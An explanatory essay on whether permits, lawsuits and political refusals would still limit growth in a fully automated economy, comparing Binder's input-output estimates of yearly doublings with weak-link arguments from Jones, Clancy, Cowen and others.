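# Would red tape still slow growth in a fully automated economy?

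## What the question is and what growth forecasts assume

In a fully automated economy, machines can do all the mental and physical work of producing goods and more machines. No such economy exists yet, but several researchers have tried to work out how fast one could grow. A common answer is that its physical output could double about once a year, whereas today's economies take decades. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively estimates that robots that build more robots might double in number in a time "on the order of a year". A critic objected that mines alone take far longer than that to open. Tom Davidson asked in reply how much of the delay was bureaucracy, and pointed out that the post "assumes no human bottlenecks to simplify".

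A human bottleneck is a step in production that waits on a human decision, consent or action even when machines could do the rest. The most familiar kind is red tape, which includes the permits, reviews, hearings, inspections and litigation that a project must get through before or during construction. A growth forecast can reasonably begin by leaving all of this out, to isolate what machines could do on their own. But that leaves open whether permits, lawsuits and political refusals would still hold growth near its present pace if labour and machinery became cheap and plentiful, or would only add a few months to a very fast schedule.

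### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters in this debate switch between growth rates and doubling times. If g is the continuous yearly growth rate, output multiplies by e^g each year. It doubles when e^(gt) reaches 2, which happens after t = 0.693/g years.

| Growth rate g | Doubling time | Rise over twelve months | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 3.0% | 1.35 |
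| 10% | 6.9 years | 10.5% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 35% | 20 |
| 100% | 8.3 months | 172% | about 22,000 |

The bottom row can be misread, because a continuous rate of 100% is faster than a yearly doubling. Growth compounds within the year, so output that doubles once a year has a g of about 69%. At 3%, the continuous and yearly rates are nearly the same. Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's, often put at 30% a year or more. A yearly doubling is more than twice that threshold.

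The table also helps explain why red tape might matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow-growing one. At 3% growth, a two-year wait for a permit is less than a tenth of the time output takes to double. In an economy that doubles every year, output would quadruple during the same wait.

### Why labour limits growth today

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the case for yearly doublings to a general audience in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so AGI would lead to full automation.

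He points out that in the present economy nobody can manufacture workers, and a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. A standard textbook formula gives a rough sense of the effect. If capital has a third of the weight in production and labour two thirds, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, while doubling the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Since the workforce grows slowly, adding machines soon stops being worthwhile. Binder notes that people therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what wears out.

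Robots and the computers that run them would change this because factories could produce workers as well as equipment. The economy could then reinvest its output in both, in whatever proportion production required, and nothing in the formula would force returns down. The fastest growth such an economy could sustain by reinvesting all its output is its Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it. That rate depends heavily on capital intensity, the value of equipment and structures needed per dollar of yearly output. Binder takes the figures for capital intensity from US government accounts of what each industry buys and owns.

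In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham reaches a similar result with a simpler model. He supposes that there are 100 million human-equivalent AIs and that their number doubles every year, and he treats them as ordinary labour in the textbook formula. He calculates that the extra labour alone raises output by a third each year. (With his own weights the figure should be 59%, but the error doesn't weaken his argument.) Capital then grows as well, and output is soon doubling roughly every year.

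Economists who expect much slower growth mostly accept this reasoning. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of many tasks in which having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If machines take over every task within a finite time, growth in the model explodes. But if 5% of tasks stay with people permanently, even machines that are infinitely good at the other 95% bring only a one-off gain of about 3.6 times, given the degree of substitutability used in the paper. Growth then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year.

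So growth depends heavily on the last few tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti have in mind work such as running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia, and their model has no term for regulation. But a law can also require that a person do a task. If every new plant needs a person's signature, and the supply of signatures grows slowly, the signature would act in their model much like a task that can't be automated, however capable the machines doing the other tasks are.

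### Physical output is not GDP

The yearly doublings are in physical output, meaning the quantity of goods, energy and structures an economy produces. Most economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which weights each good and service by what people spend on it. Binder does not convert one into the other, arguing that goods made entirely by machines would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor measure of their importance.

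Real GDP can grow much more slowly than the physical output of factories. In an invented example, factory goods make up a fifth of spending and their output doubles in a year, while haircuts, childcare and everything else grow by 2%. Real GDP then rises by about 22%. If falling prices had already shrunk factory goods to a twentieth of spending, GDP would rise by only about 7% with the same physical doubling. Planning approval applies to the physical build-up of machines, power stations and weapons, and a forecast of single-digit GDP growth does not by itself rule out a very rapid build-up.

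### Four things red tape can do

Regulation can slow growth in several ways, and an economy with limitless machine labour would cope with some much better than others.

A rule can make a project more expensive without stopping it. For example, a homeowner who wants to build an extension pays an application fee and perhaps an engineer to certify the drawings.

A rule can impose a delay. A café owner with a finished kitchen, for example, cannot open until a health inspector visits. The owner mainly loses time, though rent is still due. Large projects involve both approval time and build time. Approval time runs from the first application to legal permission to build or operate, and build time runs from breaking ground to first operation. More robots and longer shifts can shorten build time, but they don't directly shorten approval time.

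Authorities can also cap how much they approve, either on purpose or because they have limited staff. Many cities issue a fixed number of taxi licences, so doubling the number of applicants doesn't put more taxis on the road. Approval capacity is the amount of new construction that authorities can or will approve in a year. If it stays flat, any construction that depends on it stays flat too.

Finally there is refusal. The council votes down the block of flats, and neither money nor patience will get it built on that site.

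A single procedure can have all of these effects. An environmental review costs money and takes months, the office that handles it can process only so many files, and the answer may be no. Forecasters who say they have allowed for regulation may have allowed for only one of these effects.

### The spread of forecasts

The low forecasts come from a survey that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, both to 2030 and to 2050. The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year for 2045–49. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, forecast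 4.0%, and AI experts 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay the use of these systems. The answers therefore include some allowance for red tape, but nobody can say how much, because each respondent gave a single number that covered all factors.

Jones and Tonetti get growth of just 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues in its historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10% by 2040. They warn in their draft that the numbers may change, and a later version of the fast scenario has growth at 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones. The blogger expects at least 30% by then. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the start is slow because growth speeds up only once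 the vast majority of the weak links have gone.

Sytsma (2025) gives an intermediate forecast in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research institute RAND. He simulates an economy in which autonomous AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and finds average growth of 4–6% a year to 2045, 3.8 percentage points more than if AI remains a tool. The results vary widely, and the advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045 where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma assumes there are no major transition costs or policy constraints.

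The other camp's figures are much higher. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), the technical version of his argument, gives a maximum growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, depending on how hard the factories run, and slower growth once people consume part of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows production methods to change, which raises his central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year.

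| Forecast | Growth and doubling time | Full automation? | Regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall view | GDP: 2.5% a year, 28 years | No | Left to respondents' judgement |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario, 2045–49 | GDP: 3.5% to 5.3% a year, 20 to 13 years | Nearly; most tasks | Left to respondents' judgement |
| Jones and Tonetti | GDP per person: 2.5% by 2075 or near 10% by 2040, 28 or 7 years | Only in one variant | Not modelled |
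| Sytsma | GDP: 4–6% a year, 17 to 12 years | Possible; extent varies by simulation | Assumed away |
| Cunningham | Output: roughly one year | Yes | Discussed, not modelled |
| Forethought | Robots: about one year; "a few years" in its appendix | Yes | Assumed away |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | Physical output: 9 to 14 months; 1.2 to 2.2 years after consumption | Yes | Not modelled |
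| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | Physical output: 4 to 8 months | Yes | Not modelled |

No row combines full automation with an explicit term for regulation. The closest exception is a claim in the summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, that output would double roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Part 1 only partly supports that claim. Binder uses data on what American industry held and bought in 2017, so his figures should already include, at least roughly, what firms were then paying to comply with regulation. His calculation also allows for build time, but not for approval time, caps or refusals.

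It is hard to say how much of the gap between the two camps is due to red tape. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to weak links, the tasks that stay slow when others speed up. Binder thinks that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey by Karger and colleagues is some evidence against his view, because their experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and much less about whether it would arrive. But AI that can do "most tasks" still leaves some that it cannot do, and in a weak-link model those could explain much of the caution about growth.

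Current data will not settle this question. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and as of July 2026 the lab had found no decisive evidence of one.

There are three positions on red tape itself. Binder grants that regulation will slow deployment but treats it as close to negligible, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the profits would be so large that somebody would allow it. The economist Matt Clancy leans towards the opposite view, that rules are decisive. According to Cunningham's summary of a 2023 debate, Clancy argued that regulation is one of the bottlenecks to explosive growth from AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu leave the matter undecided. They give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives, and Karger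 and colleagues report that regulation is one reason they are not more confident.

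## The case that machines, not rules, set the pace

Binder's view that regulation would make little difference rests mostly on a calculation about machines, which suggests that the economy could grow by about 60% a year. Regulation would have to prevent 95% of that growth to bring the rate back to 3%. If it prevented three quarters, the economy would still grow by 15% a year.

His data already include much of what American firms spent on complying with regulation in 2017. Anyone who thinks a regulated economy could not double every year or two therefore has to explain which part of regulation the data leave out.

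### Two rough estimates

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of cheap AI to run it. They first ask how long a factory would take to produce as much value as it is worth. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could do this in one year, and one that adds $500 million a year would need two.

They apply this to the whole of US manufacturing, giving its value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions. The data in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* put private plant and equipment across the US economy at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing cannot have held only a five-thousandth of that. The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which gives 2.1 years. (The note's summary table also prints its two formulas upside down, though the calculations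 use them correctly.)

The sector would need 2.1 years to pay for a copy of itself if none of the new factories produced anything in the meantime. If they started work at once and reinvested their own output, capital would grow at 48% a year and double in 17 months. Replacing worn-out machines would lengthen the doubling time, so two years is a fair starting point.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of two years is too optimistic in some respects. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, although they consider this a small problem because ambitious projects have finished faster. The figure also ignores labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh that. AI that ran every machine superhumanly well might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. They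 settle on "roughly 1 year or less", an estimate that depends heavily on a productivity gain nobody has yet observed.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three shifts, and they assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

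Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the five-month estimate to one to two years, for two reasons. First, a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of the building and its machines over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover the whole cost, and the charge would be ten times as high. Second, a five-month doubling would mean putting up factories in weeks, where builders now take one to two years. Both problems become manageable if doubling takes about two years. In that time a robot earns $480,000, enough to cover a fivefold increase in the factory charge. If half of a robot's present cost is pay for human engineers and managers, free AI labour would halve that cost and bring the doubling time back to about a year.

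They put less weight on this estimate than on the one from manufacturing data. The agreement between the two is only weak evidence, because each arrives at one year after a twofold adjustment based largely on judgement. Binder also helped suggest the manufacturing approach to them, so his later result is not fully independent. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

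### How Binder's method works

A factory cannot copy itself without steel, cement and electricity, and the industries that supply them need machines from other factories. A ratio for manufacturing alone is weak evidence about the mines and power stations that would have to grow with it.

Binder handles this with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. As Binder explains, the US Census Bureau asks firms every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into a grid. One entry might be the electricity smelters use for each dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but Binder's approach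 relies on the same proportions holding through a far bigger change.

In the simplest case, an economy makes only one product. Suppose a workshop has 100 machine tools and makes 70 new ones a year, ten of which replace worn-out tools. If it uses the other 60 to make more tools, its stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in 14 months. This rate, called the workshop's Von Neumann growth rate, depends on how much the equipment produces and how quickly it wears out, not on wages.

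Part 1 does the same for 398 sectors at once. Let x be the list of what each sector produces in a year. Some of it goes on inputs that other sectors use up (Ax), some replaces worn-out capital (Dx), and the rest becomes new capital. If B is each sector's capital intensity, an economy in which every sector grows at the same rate g must satisfy

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, so that Ix is simply total output. The left side is what remains after running costs and wear, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. A standard theorem guarantees a single highest value of g for which every sector's output is positive, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

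In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today. Machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Consumer goods mostly disappear, because they don't help make more machines. Binder cautions that relative prices would shift during such a change, so these shares are only a rough guide.

The answer also depends on how many hours factories run. With free labour and 2017 operating hours, g is 0.61. It rises to 0.85 under what Binder calls emergency utilisation, where every plant runs around the clock as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling. If nothing ever stopped, g would reach 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

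### From 0.85 down to 0.32

Binder then brings in the costs and delays that the free-labour figure leaves out, one after another.

| Growth rate per year | 2017 operating hours | Emergency utilisation | No downtime | Doubling time at emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| With the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
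| With doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| With construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| After consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Robots make surprisingly little difference. Binder assumes a body that costs $30,000 in mass production and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working almost continuously, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. For the computers, he uses Carlsmith's estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain. On that basis, a $425,000 installation of eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. The plausible range for Carlsmith's figure spans four orders of magnitude, so Binder also tries costs ten times higher for both robots and computing. Growth at emergency utilisation then falls to 0.46, which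 is still a doubling every 18 months.

Commenting as djbinder, he said he was assuming that the research needed to create AI and robot workers was already complete. He wrote that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag, though he expected it to be temporary. He also doubted that chip production would be the bottleneck, because chips are a small part of the capital required and a larger industry could compensate for long lead times.

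Mining gets harder as the best deposits run out. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and an economy twice the present size would have to use ore of around 0.37%. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the economy's first several doublings. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this lowers growth by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. In this calculation, poorer mines cost more to equip but take no longer to open.

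Energy is a bigger problem. Binder says that the doubled cost of mining and fuel in his summary also allows for the switch to a renewable grid. But his separate estimates of the growth rate without fossil fuels are 0.45 with solar power and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power. Those estimates use projected 2030 costs and leave out construction lags. The comparable rate with fossil fuels is 0.79. A climate law that ruled out burning coal and gas on this scale would therefore slow growth more than all the robots, mining costs and lags in the table combined. Binder accepts that electrification at today's costs would make doubling times closer to two years than one.

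Construction lags matter because capital produces nothing while it waits. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital, which today's firms can tolerate. But if the economy is growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, everything else in it grows nearly fivefold in that time. Binder raises each good's capital requirement to account for the growth lost during its lag. This adjustment lowers the growth rate, which reduces the loss from waiting, so he repeats the calculation until the rate settles.

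Binder's summary uses average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average lag for a structure is only about half its construction time, because builders install much of the material near the end. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a build of roughly a year. This is a cautious assumption, since Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months, and he points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

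He also tries much longer lags, and the results are some of the best evidence for his side. If equipment arrives in about five weeks and there is no mining adjustment, an average lag of two years for structures cuts growth from 0.75 to 0.48. That lag corresponds to buildings that take about four years to put up, and the economy still doubles in 17 months. But he applies the long lag only to structures, which make up about half of the capital, and he assumes that every project that starts gets finished.

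The last row of the table accounts for people wanting to consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard formula in which people weigh consumption now against being richer later, and gets 0.32 at emergency utilisation. This means reinvesting a little over half of what the economy could reinvest. The result is sensitive to how patient people are, and Binder notes that fear of war or catastrophe could make them invest less. He also argues that countries and firms that consumed too much would soon fall behind their rivals.

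### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. The United States currently has far too few machine works and far too many shops and offices. Binder uses a separate 71-sector model to show how that mix might change without consumption ever falling below its present level. He tracks energy output because everything else depends on it and because power supply is slow to expand. According to Binder, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

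The first doubling of energy output is very sensitive to delay. If half of output is invested, it takes 2.6 years when new plants work immediately, 4.3 years with a six-month lag on all new capital, and 5.8 years with a one-year lag. A year's delay per project therefore delays the first doubling by about three years, because each round of power stations and machine works has to supply the next. For plausible lags and rates of saving, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. With the six-month lag, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years.

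That makes the transition more vulnerable to slow approvals than the steady growth that follows it. The lags in this model are again physical, for construction and installation. If permits added a year to every project and firms could not apply ahead of time, the pattern suggests the first doubling would take several years longer. Binder could reasonably reply that seven or eight years is still very quick for an economy that now takes decades to double.

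### Which human bottlenecks the figures include

Compliance costs appear in the tables as equipment and as purchases. A cement works that has to fit dust filters owns more equipment per dollar of cement, and its fees to outside lawyers and environmental consultants count as purchases. In the model, both costs grow in proportion to output, however large the economy becomes.

Even a big increase in such costs would not bring back ordinary growth. If new rules doubled the cost of all capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.59 to a little under 0.3, by a rough calculation, and the economy would still double about every two and a half years. An objection to Binder based only on compliance costs is therefore unlikely to succeed.

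The model does not carry forward the compliance work of a firm's own employees in the same way, because it counts them as labour and replaces them with machines, including any safety officer whom the law requires to be human. It also treats everything left after materials and wear, including taxes on production, as available for reinvestment.

Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needed humans, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate only a 3.6-fold gain for the same share of tasks, and Binder's figure depends on the freed workers being able to move into the remaining jobs. His argument has some force for red tape, because a country full of unemployed engineers and lawyers would have no trouble finding people to read applications. But reading an application is only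 part of approving it, and those people couldn't issue a mining permit unless the law gave them the authority.

The data also include some waiting time, but at too low a cost. Measured capital already reflects the cost of waiting at the interest rates of the day (Part 1). Binder corrects that cost for the months a factory spends under construction, because waiting costs much more in a fast-growing economy, but not for the years a firm may spend waiting for permission to start. Approval time is therefore counted at 2017 interest rates, if at all.

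*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* is more explicit about this. In its main scenario, Binder removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes that physical work matches the fastest demonstrated durations. He also leaves out order backlogs, so a large power transformer takes three months to fabricate, although buyers may wait years for delivery. This makes sense for transformers, because a long queue is a reason to build another factory, but permit applicants can't shorten their queue by building another planning office.

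None of the models includes a limit on how much construction the authorities can approve. Yet construction's share of output rises about fourfold in the fastest-growing mix. Planning departments would face roughly four times as much building even if the economy stayed the same size, and that amount would double each time the economy doubled.

Refusals are missing for a different reason. The tables cover only existing firms and plants that were built, so they can include what successful applicants paid but not how many applicants failed. A refinery that a county turned down in 2010, for example, bought no steel and used no equipment in 2017, so it doesn't affect the figures.

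The move to emergency utilisation may also set aside some rules, because that benchmark removes all constraints on working hours. It accounts for much of the speed in Binder's headline numbers. Many factories close at night because they lack staff or orders, problems that robots and rapid growth would solve. Others close because of local limits on noise or lorry traffic. At 2017 operating hours, the growth rate after mining costs and lags is 0.45, a doubling every 18 months.

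Comparisons between countries don't fill these gaps. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US rate on the same basis is 0.54. These rates don't show whether planning law matters much, because a country where permits take five years could get the same rate as one where they take five weeks if their factories were equally productive once open.

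Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He seems right about the calculations. They are good evidence that a shortage of machines would not keep growth near today's pace, but Binder's further claim that people would let the machines multiply depends on his argument about rival jurisdictions, which the input-output tables can't test.

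### Faster machines and fixed delays

Growth is faster in Part 3 because firms can choose methods suited to cheap robot labour. They no longer need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs, and with that scenario's lags, this change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. They can also build equipment that is cheaper and wears out sooner, run every plant more like the best ones, and use more labour with fewer machines. Together, the four changes give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

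Binder also lets the model borrow methods from older American input-output tables, going back to 1947. A steel mill of that time employed many more workers but used less capital per tonne, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free. Together with the other improvements, this raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84. But plants of 1947 predate the main federal laws on clean air and water, so some of the capital they save may be pollution equipment. To that extent, the calculation leaves out compliance costs that the 2017 tables included.

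*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) goes further and estimates how fast an energy system could reproduce with decades of engineering progress. The limit is the system's energy payback time, which is how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. Binder's tables give about 1.6 years for utility-scale solar power today. Much of the material in a present-day panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a minimal system with thin panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission that lasts one year and has a payback time of about ten days.

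The factories that make the system also take energy to build, and materials take time to process. When Binder includes both, he gets a doubling time of 16 days, and 9 to 23 days for the other versions he considers. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and he worked it out with the help of an AI model. He doesn't claim that the whole economy could grow this fast, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains.

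A system like this would need a great deal of land very quickly. By Binder's figures, 100 terawatts would cover about a sixtieth of what he counts as all land. With a doubling time of 16 days, growing from 18 terawatts, which he gives as the present level, to 100 would take about six weeks. If panels that last a year needed a new permit for each replacement, a developer who waited a year for approval would wait as long as the panels lasted.

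At these speeds a fixed delay matters even more. During a one-year wait for a permit, an economy growing at the rates in Part 3 could double between one and a half and three times, and an energy system that doubles every 16 days could do so 23 times. Binder does study delays in Part 4, adding time for transport and handling at every link in the supply chain. These delays become the main limit on growth as the payback time shrinks. The longest delay he tries is twelve days per link, about a thirtieth of the one-year permit wait.

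## The case that human institutions set the pace

Many people who expect slow growth accept that machines could in principle multiply about as fast as Binder calculates. They doubt that an economy would ever grow that fast, because much of its activity has to wait for a planning officer, a drug regulator or a vote.

### Industries that computers did not speed up

The economist Eli Dourado made this case in a 2023 essay, *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, which examined what was holding back four of the largest parts of the American economy. He argued that land-use rules held back housing, and that the difficulty of getting permission to build was the main obstacle in energy and transport. In health, he blamed clinical trials, whose cost he says has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. He thinks better software would do little to remove any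 of these obstacles.

Dourado argues from the history of computers, which spread everywhere while productivity grew slowly, except for a spurt between 1995 and 2005. He remembers trying online video over a dial-up modem in 1998, getting about one frame a second, and deciding it would never work. He was wrong about that, but he says he would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

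Another explanation for that record is that computers couldn't lay bricks or nurse patients. Housebuilding might have stayed slow because of zoning or because builders were scarce, and the productivity figures are consistent with either. Dourado was also writing about AI in the near future, well short of full automation. But part of his argument still applies to a fully automated economy, since cheap labour would not by itself give anyone the right to build on land.

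### A long list of small obstacles

In *The Great Inflection*, published in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether growth would reach at least ten times the average of the past century, and stay there for a decade, if AI could do most or all human work. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu initially put it at 65%.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are physical, such as the time a crop takes to grow, but many are legal. Car makers in America usually have to sell through a dealer. Builders need planning permission, often with an environmental assessment, and drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug. Lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy expects governments to rewrite these rules eventually, but at the usual speed of democratic politics.

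Clancy doesn't think any one obstacle would be enough. A few industries might face hardly any obstacles and progress explosively, but unless demand for their products grew a lot, they would soon make up little of GDP. So Clancy's GDP forecast is compatible with a robot industry that doubles every year, and he and Binder may disagree less about physical output than one would think from their numbers. The obstacles on Clancy's list that matter most to Binder's forecast are those that stop people building, above all planning permission.

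Besiroglu had two main replies about regulation. The first was that the cost of training an AI system falls by about 60% a year, so hobbyists would soon be able to do what only large firms can do now, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop them. This works for software but not for red tape on physical plants such as steelworks, which can't be hidden. The second was that AI could raise output by orders of magnitude, which would give people a powerful reason to remove the rules or get round them. He added that if human labour lost most of its value, the owners of AI might gain a large say in regulation.

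Clancy answered that these replies assume an AI powerful enough to transform politics, when AI's power was part of the debate. This objection is fair against a forecast about AI in general, but weaker against Binder, who asks what would happen after full automation.

Clancy also relies on history. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), citing an essay by Charles Jones, reports that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and a 100-million-fold rise in computing power did not change that trend. This is a good reason to be wary of predictions that a new technology will speed up growth, but it is poor evidence that red tape sets the pace, because federal law didn't require environmental impact statements until 1970 and growth was no faster in the century before. Besiroglu argues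 that the trend held because none of the earlier inventions could replace workers in every kind of job, so growth still depended on a slowly growing population.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on habit and organisation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology and putting it to use, and argue that there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. This is a strong argument that full automation would arrive slowly. It applies less to an economy that is already automated, where a new factory would have robots from the start and no old routines to unlearn, although the office that licensed the factory might still have many old routines.

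### Cowen's human bottlenecks

In an interview published in January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen why AI wouldn't bring growth of 20% a year. Cowen added up the parts of the American economy that he expects to use AI badly. By his rough guesses, government is 18% of the economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Adding nonprofits brings his total to about half, and he thinks it would take perhaps 30 years for something better to replace these institutions. The true share is probably lower, because he counts some institutions twice. State schools, for example, are part of both government and education.

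Patel objected that the usual explanation for such sectors, known as cost disease, depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers cut hair no faster than they used to, but barbershops have to pay them more as other jobs become more productive. If AI could give every barbershop a thousand extra workers, that shortage should disappear. Cowen thinks it would move somewhere else, because the more intelligence there is, the more other constraints limit what it can do. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him naming energy, data, regulation and "institutional sluggishness" as possible constraints. He points out that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although many people know how to supply it.

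He told Patel that AI might cut the time to develop a drug from 20 years to ten, but that the drug would still have to get through clinical trials and regulation. He also expects opposition to grow as AI visibly changes the world, partly from parents who raised their children for a different kind of life. If he is right, faster growth would make permission harder to get. None of the growth models covered so far includes this effect.

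Cowen forecasts that AI will add about half a percentage point to yearly growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he calls this "very much a guess" and admits that he can't explain why growth has stayed so close to 2%. His estimate has barely changed since. In a recent talk, he still expected human bottlenecks to hold growth to about 2.5%, according to a description reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He doesn't derive the number from a model, so it is hard to say what evidence would change it.

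### How a small fixed input limits output

Jones and his co-authors express this intuition mathematically. Suppose machines do the first 95% of a 24-hour job and an official does the last 5%, which takes 72 minutes. Even if the machines become infinitely fast, the job still takes 72 minutes, so one official working around the clock can finish at most 20 jobs a day.

In general, let X be what machines supply and H what only people can supply. Both start at 1, and output is

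Y = 1/(0.95/X + 0.05/H)

If H stays at 1, the first fraction shrinks towards zero as X grows, and output Y approaches but never exceeds 1/0.05 = 20. The table shows what happens if X doubles every year.

| Year | Machine input X | Output Y | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 70% |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 37% |
| 7 | 128 | 17.4 | 13% |
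| 10 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 2% |

The fixed input hardly matters in the first year, and growth stays above 30% for five years. By the tenth year growth has fallen to 2%, even though the machines are still doubling. But output still rises twentyfold, about as much as it would in a century of 3% annual growth. So a fixed human input can end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

H is a weak link of the kind Jones describes. Conversable Economist repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals had gone brittle in the cold. The post adds its own remark that organisational and political change could be a weak link too.

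The limit is tighter when producers can't easily use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which lowers the ceiling from 20 to the 3.6 mentioned earlier.

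With so little substitution, even extreme automation raises output only modestly. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by no more than about 2%. If machines became infinitely good at half of the work people now do, which accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19%. (Conversable Economist describes this as half of all economic inputs, but the formula would then give 35%.) If the elasticity of substitution were 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output.

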